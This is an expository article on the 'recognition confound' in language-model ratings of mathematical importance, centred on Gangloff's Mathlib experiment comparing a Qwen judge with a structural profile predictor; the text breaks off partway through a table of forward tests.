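# Fame and recognition in language-model ratings of mathematical importance

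## How fame can pass for mathematical judgment

Researchers now use language models to help decide which mathematics deserves attention. A model prompted to rate or compare the significance of theorems or conjectures is called a language-model judge. Some researchers use these judges to study whether a machine can reproduce mathematicians' sense of what matters. Others build them into programs that invent conjectures, where the judge filters out poor candidates. In both uses, the ratings may reflect a result's fame, because the model was trained on writing about mathematics as well as on the mathematics itself. It may rate the prime number theorem highly because thousands of pages describe it as a landmark, and remembering those descriptions doesn't help it rate a statement that nobody has written down before.

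Discovery programs need a way to judge which true statements matter, because there are far too many of them. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. Start with k true propositions and, at each step, join every pair from the step before with "and". Ignoring small factors, the number of propositions grows as k, k², k⁴, k⁸, so ten propositions become about a hundred million after three steps, all true and none interesting. Their criteria for an autonomous discovery agent therefore require it to pick out a few of its proposals as especially interesting. A separate criterion requires independent checks on that choice, including human evaluation.

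Proofs have become much easier to produce. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, cites the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture by an internal OpenAI model and Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and argues that the bottleneck is now selection. People usually select results with a language model or a single hand-picked quantity, such as the ratio of proof length to statement length. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, instead used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a measure of interestingness. Asking a language model is easy, but Gangloff remarks that nobody knows whether the answer reflects the result itself or the model's memory of results that became known.

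### Critics inside conjecture generators

Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, have an agent start from one paper, follow its citations in both directions, record how each theorem modifies earlier ones, and propose a single new conjecture. A second model, acting as referee, then decides whether a strong researcher in the area should spend substantial time on the conjecture. It can search the literature and run computations, and it must label the conjecture significant, routine, not interesting or impossible to assess. It may choose "significant" only if it can state what mathematicians would learn from settling the question. It also gives scores from 1 to 3, including one for ambition, where 1 is a routine exercise, 2 a substantial project and 3 a major open problem.

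A panel of three models then compared conjectures in pairs. For 12 of the 30 starting papers, Kambhamettu and colleagues also asked the mathematician who had written those papers to choose between the conjectures, without saying which method had produced each one. The mathematician agreed with the panel's majority on 9 of the 12 pairs, a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One expert's choices on 12 pairs are weak evidence, but many such systems have less.

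Some critics give a label instead of a number. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research critic that looks for the closest known result, subtracts its routine consequences, and checks whether anything nonroutine is left. The critic then labels the proposal as surviving, needing repair or needing rejection, or labels the audit incomplete.

Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, have GPT Pro write candidate conjectures and then, under a second prompt, score them on ten-point scales for foundationality, novelty and potential significance. A later stage checks that Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, accepts each statement and that two automatic tools fail to prove it. GPT Pro's scores are therefore the pipeline's only measure of a conjecture's value.

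Wong and colleagues sensibly instruct the generator not to reuse the templates of famous conjectures, but a candidate can still benefit from its association with a famous problem. Of the twenty candidates, the one with the highest foundationality score (9.0) concerns four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, the subject of the mass gap problem, and their account of its significance begins with the standing of that problem. The candidate may well deserve its 9, but part of the score may reflect the problem's fame, and we cannot tell from the score alone. A famous subject is not enough for a high score, since a conjecture linking quantum entanglement to the distribution of primes got only 3.5.

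Fame can mislead people when they decide whether to trust a critic. The natural test uses theorems whose standing mathematicians have already settled, and a critic can do well by remembering that standing. Once the critic is used in a conjecture generator, recognizing a known result normally counts against the candidate. Kambhamettu and colleagues' referee must block any conjecture already in the literature. Under the scoring prompt in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026), a known result likewise ranks below a plausible new statement.

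### Importance, fame and recognition

Importance is how much mathematicians value a result. Nobody can observe this directly, so every experiment uses a countable substitute, such as a list of great theorems, a citation count or a rating by human readers. Gangloff records whether people have singled a result out by listing it, naming it, citing it or stating it in an introduction, and assumes only that the more a group cares about a result, the more likely the group is to single it out. These substitutes are imperfect, since a theorem may be on a list because it is useful for teaching, and the reliability of any claim about importance depends on the measure used.

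Fame is how often and how prominently people discuss a result in text that a model may have trained on. The most visible part of it is the canon, the results that courses teach and that surveys and lists present as landmarks. Recognition occurs when the model identifies a statement as a known result, whether or not it says so. The recognition confound is the mistake of reading a rating as a judgment of the result when the rating partly reflects recognition of a famous one.

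A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. If a theorem first appears after that date, the training data can't reflect its fame. This is why researchers use temporal holdouts, which are tests on results, or on judgments of results, from after the cutoff.

Most of the relevant experiments measure a judge's performance with the AUROC. This is the probability that the judge gives a higher score to a randomly chosen result that mathematicians selected than to a randomly chosen result that they did not, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that gives every theorem an 8 and a judge that gives every theorem a 2 both get 0.5.

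### Two paths to a high rating

Important results tend to become famous. Other mathematicians need them, so they cite them, teach them and write surveys about them, producing a large amount of text that goes into training data. A language-model judge can then give one of these theorems a high rating either by assessing what it states, how strong its hypotheses are and what its proof draws on, or by reproducing its reputation. Because the reputation also stems from the theorem's importance, both methods produce sensible-looking ratings for well-known theorems.

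Fame has other causes as well. People have had more time to mention older theorems, and a theorem with a name is easier to talk about than "Proposition 4.7". Results simple enough for a first course appear in many textbooks, whatever researchers think of them. In Metamath, a library of computer-checked proofs, Gangloff found that results named after a person are mostly substantial theorems, such as Sylow's, while results with other names are mostly elementary laws, such as the commutative law. The commutative law is one of the best-known statements in mathematics, but it is not the kind of result anyone would want a discovery agent to look for.

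An invented example shows how a judge can rate importance using only fame. Suppose the judge calls a theorem important exactly when it is famous, and the facts are as follows.

| Theorems | Important | Not important | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 old and famous | 16 | 4 | important |
| 80 old and obscure | 20 | 60 | not important |
| 100 new, without fame | 25 | 75 | not important |

The judge correctly rates the 16 important famous theorems and the 60 unimportant obscure ones, so its accuracy on the 100 old theorems is 76%. The AUROC compares each of the 36 important old theorems with each of the 64 unimportant ones, for a total of 2,304 pairs. The judge orders 16 × 60 = 960 pairs correctly and 20 × 4 = 80 wrongly, and it ties the other 1,264. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUROC of (960 + 632) / 2,304, or 0.69.

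None of the 100 new theorems is famous, so the judge rates none of them important. It misses all 25 that are important, whereas it identified 16 of 36 in the earlier set. Every pair of an important and an unimportant theorem is tied, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Yet accuracy falls by only one point, to 75%, because the judge is right about the 75 unimportant theorems. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the judge works well on new theorems.

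The 75% accuracy comes entirely from the base rate. A judge that answered "not important" every time would score the same on the new theorems and 64% on the old ones. Accuracy is even more misleading for discovery systems, because most of what they generate is poor. If one candidate in a hundred is good, answering "no" every time is 99% accurate. The failure shows up in the AUROC, but only on the theorems without fame. On the old theorems, an AUROC of 0.69 could equally well come from a judge that recognizes famous theorems or from one with a modest but genuine ability to judge importance.

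### Why subtracting fame does not settle the matter

Dropping the famous theorems from the test would also remove many of the important ones. In the example, fame is good evidence of importance, since 80% of the famous theorems are important, compared with 25% of the obscure ones. Dropping the 20 famous theorems would remove 16 of the 36 important ones. If the strongest results are also the best known, this would remove the cases that a competent judge should find easiest.

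Keeping the famous theorems but subtracting the part of each rating that fame predicts can penalize important theorems for being famous. Suppose a flawless judge that has read nothing about any of the theorems gives 1 to every important one and 0 to the rest. Its average rating is 0.8 among the famous old theorems and 0.25 among the obscure ones. Subtracting these averages leaves an important famous theorem with 0.2 and an important obscure theorem with 0.75. The correction also attributes about a fifth of the variation in the ratings to fame, although fame played no part in producing them.

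Comparing only theorems of equal fame introduces a different distortion. Age and importance both make a theorem famous, so among equally famous theorems, the older ones will tend to be less important. A harmless bias toward old-fashioned statements would therefore make a judge look worse than it is, and a bias toward modern-looking statements would make it look better.

Statistical adjustment is still useful, because a judge that rates purely by fame gets an AUROC of 0.5 within both the famous group and the obscure group. But an adjusted score doesn't show how much of the original rating came from reading the theorem. To find that out, an experimenter has to keep reputation from influencing the rating while leaving the mathematics in place, and the right way to do this depends on how reputation influences the rating.

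### Names, statements and familiar wording

The most obvious way fame can influence a rating is through the result's name. A prompt that includes the words "Cauchy–Schwarz inequality" gives the model a cue to the result's reputation as well as its formula. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, measured how well-known names affect answers to factual questions. They kept the right answer to each multiple-choice question fixed and varied how famous the wrong answers were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. On one set of 874 questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 65.1% correctly when the wrong answers were chosen at random and 58.7% when all three were better known than the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 55.4%.

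Several small open models performed about the same, and one improved, possibly because a very famous but irrelevant name is easy to rule out. The effect is therefore moderate and depends on the model. It also concerns factual questions, and a theorem's value is a different sort of question. Abdallah and colleagues warn against a flat penalty on popular answers, because the popular answer is sometimes right. For theorems, a simple remedy is to remove the name from the prompt.

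A model can still recognize a famous theorem after its name is removed. If it sees aᵖ ≡ a (mod p) for every prime p, it can identify Fermat's little theorem from the statement alone. Everything it has read about the theorem can then influence its rating, even if its answer shows no sign of this. Asking the model for its reasons does not expose the influence, because the literature contains excellent reasons for admiring any famous theorem, and the model can repeat them as readily as the verdict. A stronger test has to change the statement or use one that nobody has written about.

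A judge may also favour a statement without identifying it, merely because the text resembles text it has seen before. The usual measure of this is surprisal, which is how improbable a text is under a language model, per token. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, compute it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity, the other common measure, is the exponential of that average, so the two rank texts identically. A new theorem can have low surprisal if it is written in standard textbook notation, but one that needs an unfamiliar definition will tend to have higher surprisal, and a judge that favours predictable text would rate it lower for that reason.

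There is decent evidence for such a taste from outside mathematics. Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that model judges rate low-perplexity text more highly than human raters do. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), this preference held no matter who had written the text, which would explain much of models' apparent preference for their own output. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges choosing between two answers that could be in different languages. It found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the judge's preference for an answer and the answer's relative perplexity, which corresponds to roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation. Even at equal perplexity differences, the judge leaned toward English over Chinese. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) logs how likely each answer is to the judge, to see whether that likelihood accounts for judges' preference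 for related models.

Other results suggest that judges don't always favor familiar material. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that judges scored identical content 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale in Hindi and Hebrew than in French, Italian or Spanish. French, Italian and Spanish are more common in training data, so a simple preference for familiar text should have produced the reverse order.

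Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the preference directly, using two families of 7-billion-parameter models and pairs of short stories. When asked which story was better, the OLMo-2 models slightly favored the more predictable one at every stage of training. The base model's preference was about 2 percentage points on an average pair, and it was the only one whose confidence interval excluded zero. The Zephyr models leaned, if anything, the other way. These are small models, and results for stories may not carry over to theorems. The most likely reading is that a preference for familiar text exists, varies by model, and is often weak.

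Whether its influence is weak or strong, fame would be hard to detect in a model's ratings of known theorems, because there it helps the model agree with mathematicians. Gangloff found that the theorems mathematicians single out in Mathlib, the main library of machine-checked mathematics for Lean, tend to have statements that are easy for a general language model to predict. Some of that may be memory, since a famous theorem's standard wording appears repeatedly in the training text, and some may be style. A surprisal score, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model, mixes the two. Surprisal is also unreliable for short texts, and many theorems fit on a single line. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that a one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely surprising until they put the writing prompt before it.

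## A judge that never sees theorem names: the Mathlib experiment

Hiding a theorem's name before asking a model to rate it takes almost no effort, and Gangloff tried it on nearly all of Mathlib. The version in the study contains 280,657 theorems. Gangloff set aside those that Lean generates automatically, those that serve the software rather than the mathematics, and instances, which register facts such as that the integers form a ring. That left 237,115 theorems written by hand, each with a statement, a machine-checked proof and a record of the earlier results the proof uses. A theorem's subfield is the top-level directory that contains it, such as Algebra or Probability.

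### Three records of selection

The study uses being singled out by mathematicians as a stand-in for importance, and Mathlib records this in three ways. Contributors begin each file with documentation that lists its main results, and the 3,205 theorems on these lists count as *marked*. Another 414 theorems, some of which may also be marked, count as *listed* because at least one of four lists kept alongside the library links to them: Freek Wiedijk's 100 famous theorems, which people use to compare proof assistants; its extension to more than 1,000 theorems; an overview of the library by area; and an undergraduate curriculum. A theorem counts as *named* if its comment in the code calls it something like "Fermat's little theorem", and a text-matching rule finds 1,684 of these.

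Each label therefore covers between 0.2% and 1.4% of the library. The labels hardly overlap. For any two labels, at most 10% of the theorems with at least one of them have both.

Gangloff treats selection as evidence of interest because mathematicians put forward, name and teach the results they value, and a theorem that nobody ever singles out is hard to call interesting. The labels also record decisions people made for their own purposes across a whole library, whereas a survey would collect a small sample's answers to a researcher's question. Selection is sometimes distorted, since a prominent author's theorem attracts more citations than an equally good one by an unknown, the name goes to whoever came first, and a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to prove in class. But these distortions affect different labels, and none of them determines what a Mathlib contributor lists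 as a file's main results. A pattern that appears in all three labels is therefore unlikely to come from any one distortion.

Gangloff adds that such distortions mostly act as noise, because no feature in the study records a theorem's author or date, and random label errors lower every AUROC without favouring any kind of theorem. This argument works well for a predictor that counts symbols and proof steps, but less well for a language model. If a theorem's reputation both put it on a list and raised the judge's rating, the label and the rating share an error, which makes the judge look better than it is.

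### The judge and its digit

The main judge is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024. Meta's larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct serves as a check. Gangloff did not train either model on the labels. The prompt addresses the model as an expert research mathematician, shows it one result from Mathlib, and asks how significant or central working mathematicians would consider it. The model must answer with a single digit, from 0 for "a routine technical lemma" to 9 for "a famous landmark theorem", and gives no explanation. A placeholder replaces the theorem's name, because a Lean name such as fermat_little can reveal which theorem it is.

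The score is not the digit itself. Gangloff takes the probability p(d) that the model assigns to each digit d as its answer and computes the average

score = Σ d · p(d) / Σ p(d),

where the sums run over the digits among the model's 20 most likely first tokens. Suppose the model gives one theorem a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.3, and gives another a 2 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.3. Its most likely answer is "2" for both. The weighted scores are (1.2 + 0.9) / 0.9 = 2.33 and (1.2 + 0.3) / 0.9 = 1.67, so the first theorem ranks higher. With ten digits for 237,115 theorems, the plain answers would leave an enormous number of ties.

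Gangloff compares theorems only with others in the same subfield, then averages the AUROC over the subfields with at least 20 selected theorems. A judge therefore can't raise its AUROC by favoring subfields where contributors mark more main results.

### A rival that reads only the structure

Gangloff compares the judge with a predictor that involves no request for an opinion. This predictor, the profile, combines fifteen features of a theorem that are available as soon as someone has proved it. Each feature is converted to a percentile φ within the subfield, and a logistic regression then finds the weights w that best predict each label:

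probability of selection = σ(b + w₁φ₁ + … + w₁₅φ₁₅), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Some features describe the statement, such as its size, its number of hypotheses and its distance from the most similar earlier result. Others describe the proof. Dependency height is the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. Another is the size of the proof divided by the size of the statement. A third is the entropy −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the theorem's direct dependencies in subfield k. It measures how widely the proof draws on the library, and is 0 if the dependencies all come from one subfield and 2 if they are spread evenly over four.

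The profile serves as a second judge with little access to reputation. For example, one can measure the height of a theorem's dependency tree without having read about the theorem. Reputation may still affect the profile. As Gangloff points out, contributors may have restated or reorganized a result in the library because it is famous. Familiarity can also affect the profile more directly, since four of the fifteen features are surprisal scores from language models.

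The profile has an advantage over the judge because it learns from the labels. To keep it from memorizing them, Gangloff fits the weights on one set of whole files and tests them on another.

### What the scores show

The table gives the AUROCs. Gangloff showed the judge the proofs of only about 24,000 theorems, so the lower rows use that subset. The profile does worse on that subset, so the upper and lower rows are not comparable.

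| Predictor | Theorems | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement features only | all | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.793 |
| Proof features only | all | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Full profile | all | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Qwen judge, statement only | all | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Full profile and Qwen judge | all | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| Full profile | subset | 0.748 | 0.775 | 0.812 |
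| Qwen judge, statement and proof | subset | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.794 |
| Llama judge, statement only | subset | 0.723 | 0.829 | 0.804 |
| Full profile and Qwen judge with proof | subset | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.835 |

When the judge is given only the statement, the profile beats it on every label. Adding the proof raises the judge's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05, which makes it roughly level with the profile on marked and named theorems. On listed theorems the judge then leads by 0.045, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.091. Gangloff's description doesn't make clear whether the lemmas cited inside a proof keep their names. If they do, those names could supply some of the extra information the judge gets from the proof.

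Combining the judge with the fifteen features works better than using either alone, so the judge is doing something other than estimating those features. The two language models agree closely (a rank correlation of 0.895), so the results aren't specific to Qwen.

These scores are good but would make a poor filter. An AUROC of 0.814 means that, on average, 18.6% of unlisted theorems rank above a listed one. In a subfield with 10,000 unlisted theorems, that is 1,860.

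Since the profile learns from the labels, it might beat the judge by picking up the habits of whoever produced each label. Gangloff's transfer tests allow a fairer comparison because they apply weights learned from one label to another. On named theorems, weights fitted to marked theorems reach 0.772 and weights fitted to listed theorems reach 0.809, which match or beat the judge's 0.767 from the statement. On marked theorems, the transferred weights reach only 0.737 and 0.706, below the judge's 0.759.

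### The case against memory

Gangloff rejects recall of famous theorems as the explanation for the judge's score of 0.82 on listed theorems, although recall alone could produce that score. If recall explained the judge's lead over the profile, the lead should be largest on the lists of landmarks and vanish on the undergraduate curriculum, but it is between 0.046 and 0.061 on every list, including the curriculum. The judge should also lead on named theorems, which are well known by construction, but it trails the profile there by 0.023.

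Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned which theorems mathematicians consider canonical. On this account, that information is more about the mathematical community than about the theorem, so no measurement of the theorem can supply it.

Gangloff gives two estimates of the judge's deficit on named theorems and does not explain why they differ. One is 0.023, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.042, and the other is 0.018, with an interval that includes zero. The deficit is therefore uncertain, though its sign is probably right because the judge is behind in both. A larger problem is that neither half of the argument distinguishes well between memory and knowledge of the canon.

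The argument fails because the undergraduate curriculum is no less famous than the landmark lists. The Lean community's *Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib*, which takes its topics from the French curriculum, includes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem and Fubini's theorem. Analysis textbooks state these results, and students often ask about them online. Some theorems, such as the mean value theorem and the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, appear in both the curriculum and a landmark list, the Lean community's *1000+ theorems*. A judge that relied entirely on fame could easily have the same lead on the curriculum as on the landmark lists.

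It might do so even if the landmarks were somewhat better known, because models are better at telling the famous from the obscure than at ranking the famous. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) asked two models with public training data to compare the popularity of pairs of people, places, organizations, artworks or products. The larger model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.80 with how often each name occurred in the training text. Among the 200 most frequent names of each type, the correlation fell to 0.51. Some of that fall is expected simply because the range is narrower, and theorems may behave differently from names. Still, a judge could treat a landmark and a textbook staple as about equally famous.

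The lists also select for fame directly. According to Bakke (2025), in *1000+ theorems*, the larger project covers theorems that have their own Wikipedia entry. The list of 100 goes back to Paul and Jack Abad's "The Hundred Greatest Theorems", and the slides *Formalizing 100 Theorems* give the Abads' first criterion as "the place the theorem holds in the literature". Their other two criteria, the quality of the proof and the unexpectedness of the result, concern the mathematics itself. A high score on these lists therefore shows agreement with a measure of importance that partly reflects fame.

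Named theorems are also a poor test, because many of them are not famous. The text-matching rule matches capitalized words followed by a word such as "theorem", "lemma" or "inequality", so it also accepts "Auxiliary lemma" and "Key technical lemma". Only 49% of the named theorems have a possessive or hyphenated name. A judge that rewards fame should rate an auxiliary lemma low, but under this label that rating counts as a mistake.

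Gangloff anticipated some of this, repeated the analysis on the 1,098 theorems named after a person, and reported that every result holds. He gives the profile's AUROC for that subset (0.836) but not the judge's, so the size of the judge's deficit there is unclear. The subset can also include theorems that aren't famous, because a comment only has to mention a famous result. For example, a technical lemma described as a step towards Hölder's inequality would qualify.

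Every named theorem has a comment in the code, so the profile might outperform the judge on them by learning what commented theorems look like. Gangloff largely ruled this out by comparing only theorems with comments. The profile still led the judge by 0.047 on named theorems and trailed it by 0.061 on listed ones.

### What the prompt asks for

Even a judge with excellent taste might report fame here, because the highest rating is for "a famous landmark theorem". A model that recognizes Fermat's little theorem and answers 9 has followed the instruction correctly. The question about what working mathematicians would consider significant also concerns opinion, and the model has read a great deal of it. Mozafari and colleagues' experiment suggests that models can estimate fame fairly accurately when asked. Ending the scale in "a result that would change how people work in its field" would at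 least remove the request for such estimates.

Models can also use fame when the question doesn't call for it. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each. The models often chose the river to which they had given the shorter length. To isolate the effect of fame, the researchers balanced the pairs so that the better-known item was the larger one exactly half the time. The models were still 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also better known.

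That effect is modest, and models with about 32 billion parameters relied more on the facts than smaller ones did. Letting a model reason in writing also made it rely more on the facts, but Gangloff's judge can't do this because it must answer immediately with a digit.

### Hiding a name does not hide a statement

A judge can still recognize a famous theorem from its statement when a placeholder replaces its name. Fermat's little theorem would be recognizable this way, as would Lagrange's four-square theorem (for every natural number n there are a, b, c and d with a² + b² + c² + d² = n), which is on the Lean community's list of 1000+ theorems. In Lean, the statement of quadratic reciprocity also contains the identifier legendreSym, for the Legendre symbol. Replacing the theorem's name doesn't remove this identifier, because it is the name of a definition.

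The Qwen2.5 models can also recite some mathematical text from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used benchmark, and checked whether they could produce the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the problems, the general Qwen2.5-7B for 21.2% and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, all three scored zero.

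Wu and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter model that Gangloff used, and they tested benchmark problems rather than Mathlib statements. Llama's small model reproduced far fewer problems than Qwen's, yet the larger Llama and Qwen judges rank theorems in almost the same order, so word-for-word memory is probably not the main source of the ratings. A model can still recognize the four-square theorem without having memorized any particular sentence about it. Measuring how often models identify unnamed statements requires separate experiments.

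### Surprisal as a measure of familiarity

The predictability of selected theorems is a further sign that familiarity matters. Gangloff measures it with the surprisal of the bare statement to Qwen3-8B-Base, a general language model. Ranking the most surprising statements first gives an AUROC of 0.298 for listed theorems and 0.295 for named ones, so ranking the *least* surprising first gives about 0.70 for both. These are the two labels most closely tied to a theorem's reputation. For marked theorems, the results contributors consider the main ones in a file, ranking the least surprising first gives 0.51, which is close to chance.

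Length accounts for some of this. Listed and named theorems tend to have longer statements, and the later parts of a long statement are usually easier to predict because the variables and notation have already appeared. But low surprisal still counts in a theorem's favour when the regression holds statement size fixed.

The surprisal of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, gives only 0.61 for listed theorems and 0.64 for named ones after the same reversal. If the general model's signal came only from how well the Lean is written, a model specialized in Lean should give at least as good a signal, so something else seems to contribute. The general model may do better because it has more information about which mathematics people discuss, but this is a guess, since the two models differ in other ways.

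Low surprisal does not prove that a statement was in the training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) studied this with OLMo-2 and Pythia, two model families whose training text is public, so a search index could count the exact copies of any sentence. The first test used surprisal to distinguish real sentences in six novels from similar sentences that did not occur in the training text, mostly made by changing one word. For an OLMo-2 model, the AUROC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999. Extra copies made no measurable difference across these three groups. For twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUROC rose to 0.83.

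Even at low counts, the models succeeded mostly because the author's word choice was better, not because they remembered the text. They preferred the author's wording to the altered version by about the same margin whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times.

Nik Khah then compared how hard the same sentence was to predict for a model from each family, which removes most differences in style and difficulty. If exposure matters, the sentence should be easier to predict for the family trained on more copies. Within each book, the correlation was about −0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Above a thousand copies the effect seems strong, but those sentences are famous in both collections, so the comparison can't separate exposure from fame.

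Few Lean statements are likely to have a thousand exact copies, so a listed theorem's low surprisal probably comes from the model having learned the mathematics in other wordings. The Lean statement of quadratic reciprocity, for example, sets the product of two Legendre symbols equal to (−1) raised to a power. A model that has learned the law from textbooks can predict the right-hand side without having seen that line of code. Its prediction still depends on familiarity with a famous result, but no test for copied text would detect that.

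None of the profile's proof features uses surprisal, yet alone they reach 0.744 on listed theorems and 0.758 on named ones. These are the study's best figures for judgment without reputation, but they are well below the full profile's 0.83 on both labels. The statement features account for the difference, and we can't tell how much of it comes from surprisal and how much from plain measurements such as size.

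Gangloff does not report whether the judge's own ratings correlate with surprisal, but evidence from other kinds of text suggests that they might. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's ratings of texts with the texts' perplexity under the same model. Texts with higher perplexity tended to get lower ratings on all 11 qualities, including originality and surprise. In *Who Judges Matters*, where the judges included Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, each judge tended to give more support to answers that were more predictable to it. Accounting for predictability removed 61% of the measured preference for answers from the judge's own model family. Neither study shows that predictability caused the ratings, since predictable text may also be better text.

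### Is knowing the canon different from recognizing fame?

Gangloff's distinction makes sense if "memory" means recalling an exact statement, since a model may know that courses teach a theorem without being able to recite it. But knowing the canon still means knowing which theorems are famous, so the distinction does not rule out a recognition confound. To apply that knowledge to an unnamed statement, the judge has to recognize the statement as a known result and then report that result's standing.

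Gangloff suggests that history may also contribute to the judge's lead. Mathematicians value a theorem more if it settled a problem that had been open for decades, and none of the fifteen features measures this. This history is a legitimate reason to value a result, but the judge can use it only if it recognizes the result from the statement. It helps with a new conjecture only if the conjecture bears on a known problem.

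The judge may instead have learned what canonical theorems have in common, such as a short conclusion about basic objects under natural hypotheses, and may rate any statement with those qualities highly. That would be better for conjecture generators, because the judge could then rate a theorem it had never seen, although it would probably undervalue good results that don't look like textbook material. The Mathlib lists can't separate this explanation from recognition, because the theorems on them both look canonical and are famous. Gangloff's tests on selections and papers from after the models' release address the problem more directly.

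Within the Mathlib data, the marked theorems are better evidence of judgment than the lists that Gangloff relies on, because most of the marked theorems are not famous. The overlaps between the labels imply that about 230 of the 3,205 marked theorems are also named and about 105 are also listed, so at most about a tenth are named or listed. A judge that ranked all of those above every unmarked theorem and ordered the rest at random would have an AUROC of about 0.55. The Qwen judge reaches 0.759 from the statement alone.

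The judge's lead over the statement features, which use the same information, is also largest on marked theorems. It leads by 0.085 there but by only 0.014 on listed theorems, and it trails by 0.026 on named ones. If fame were the main source of its ratings, the pattern should be closer to the reverse.

The judges may still recognize some theorems, because Mathlib and its documentation were public before the developers trained either judge, and a theorem can be well known without having a name or a place on a list. The task is also fairly easy, because the comparison set for a main result includes every small bookkeeping lemma in its subfield. A conjecture generator needs finer distinctions, and the judge did much worse when Gangloff asked it to pick out a theorem from close variants.

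## Predicting selections made after the model was trained

Most of the theorems on Mathlib's lists were well known before anyone trained the judge, so memory alone could produce a high score on them. A temporal holdout avoids this by testing only on what came after the training cutoff. Developers don't always publish a cutoff, but for an open-weight model such as Qwen2.5, the release date is a safe substitute because the weights don't change afterwards. The judge also has to work without web search, or it could look up reputations missing from its training data.

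### What has to be new

A theorem has three relevant dates: when someone first posed the statement, when someone proved it, and when mathematicians singled it out by listing, naming or citing it. A routine lemma is usually posed and proved at the same time, and is never singled out. A famous conjecture can remain unproved for more than a century, and mathematicians usually single it out before anyone proves it.

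The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, shows why it matters whether an experimenter dates a theorem by its statement or its proof. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, which he found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Although the theorem is one of the newest in mathematics by proof date, a judge trained in 2024 could give it a 9 from memory because its statement is one of the most famous.

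Even the formal wording is older than the proof, since Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's version exactly. Mathlib names that statement RiemannHypothesis, so a prompt could hide the new theorem's name and still show RiemannHypothesis as its entire statement.

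An experimenter who selected theorems by proof date would count the judge's rating of 9 as a successful prediction. The rating would be right, and part of the theorem's value comes from the 167 years it stayed open. But the rating would not show how the judge rates a statement that someone wrote last week. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which presumably include many intermediate statements that nobody had written down before. Those statements would make better test items, but nobody knows which of them matter.

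Many other recent theorems also settle old questions. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. Open problems are stated before they are solved, and the best-known ones appear in many papers. A holdout made up of the major theorems of 2026 would therefore probably contain many statements that were already in the models' training data.

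Checking the judge against a published ranking of open problems would not help if the ranking takes fame into account. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs, and its definition of importance includes "scholarly and historical fame". That suits a guide to open problems, but a judge could agree with the ranking just by knowing which problems are famous.

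A better safeguard is to record when someone first posed each statement. Gangloff suggests adding a feature to the profile that uses lists of open problems, such as the database of Erdős problems, to show whether a result settles a known question and how long that question had been open. An experimenter could use the same records to keep old questions out of a holdout.

Gangloff ran three forward tests, meaning tests that try to predict later selections. They differ in which of the three dates are recent.

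| Results tested | Posed | Proved | Singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems later added to Mathlib's lists | mostly decades ago | mostly decades ago | on a Mathlib list, after a cut date in 2024 or 2025 |
| Numbered results in papers from 2010–2018 | by 2018 | by 2018 | by later papers, with no separation at the judge's cutoff |
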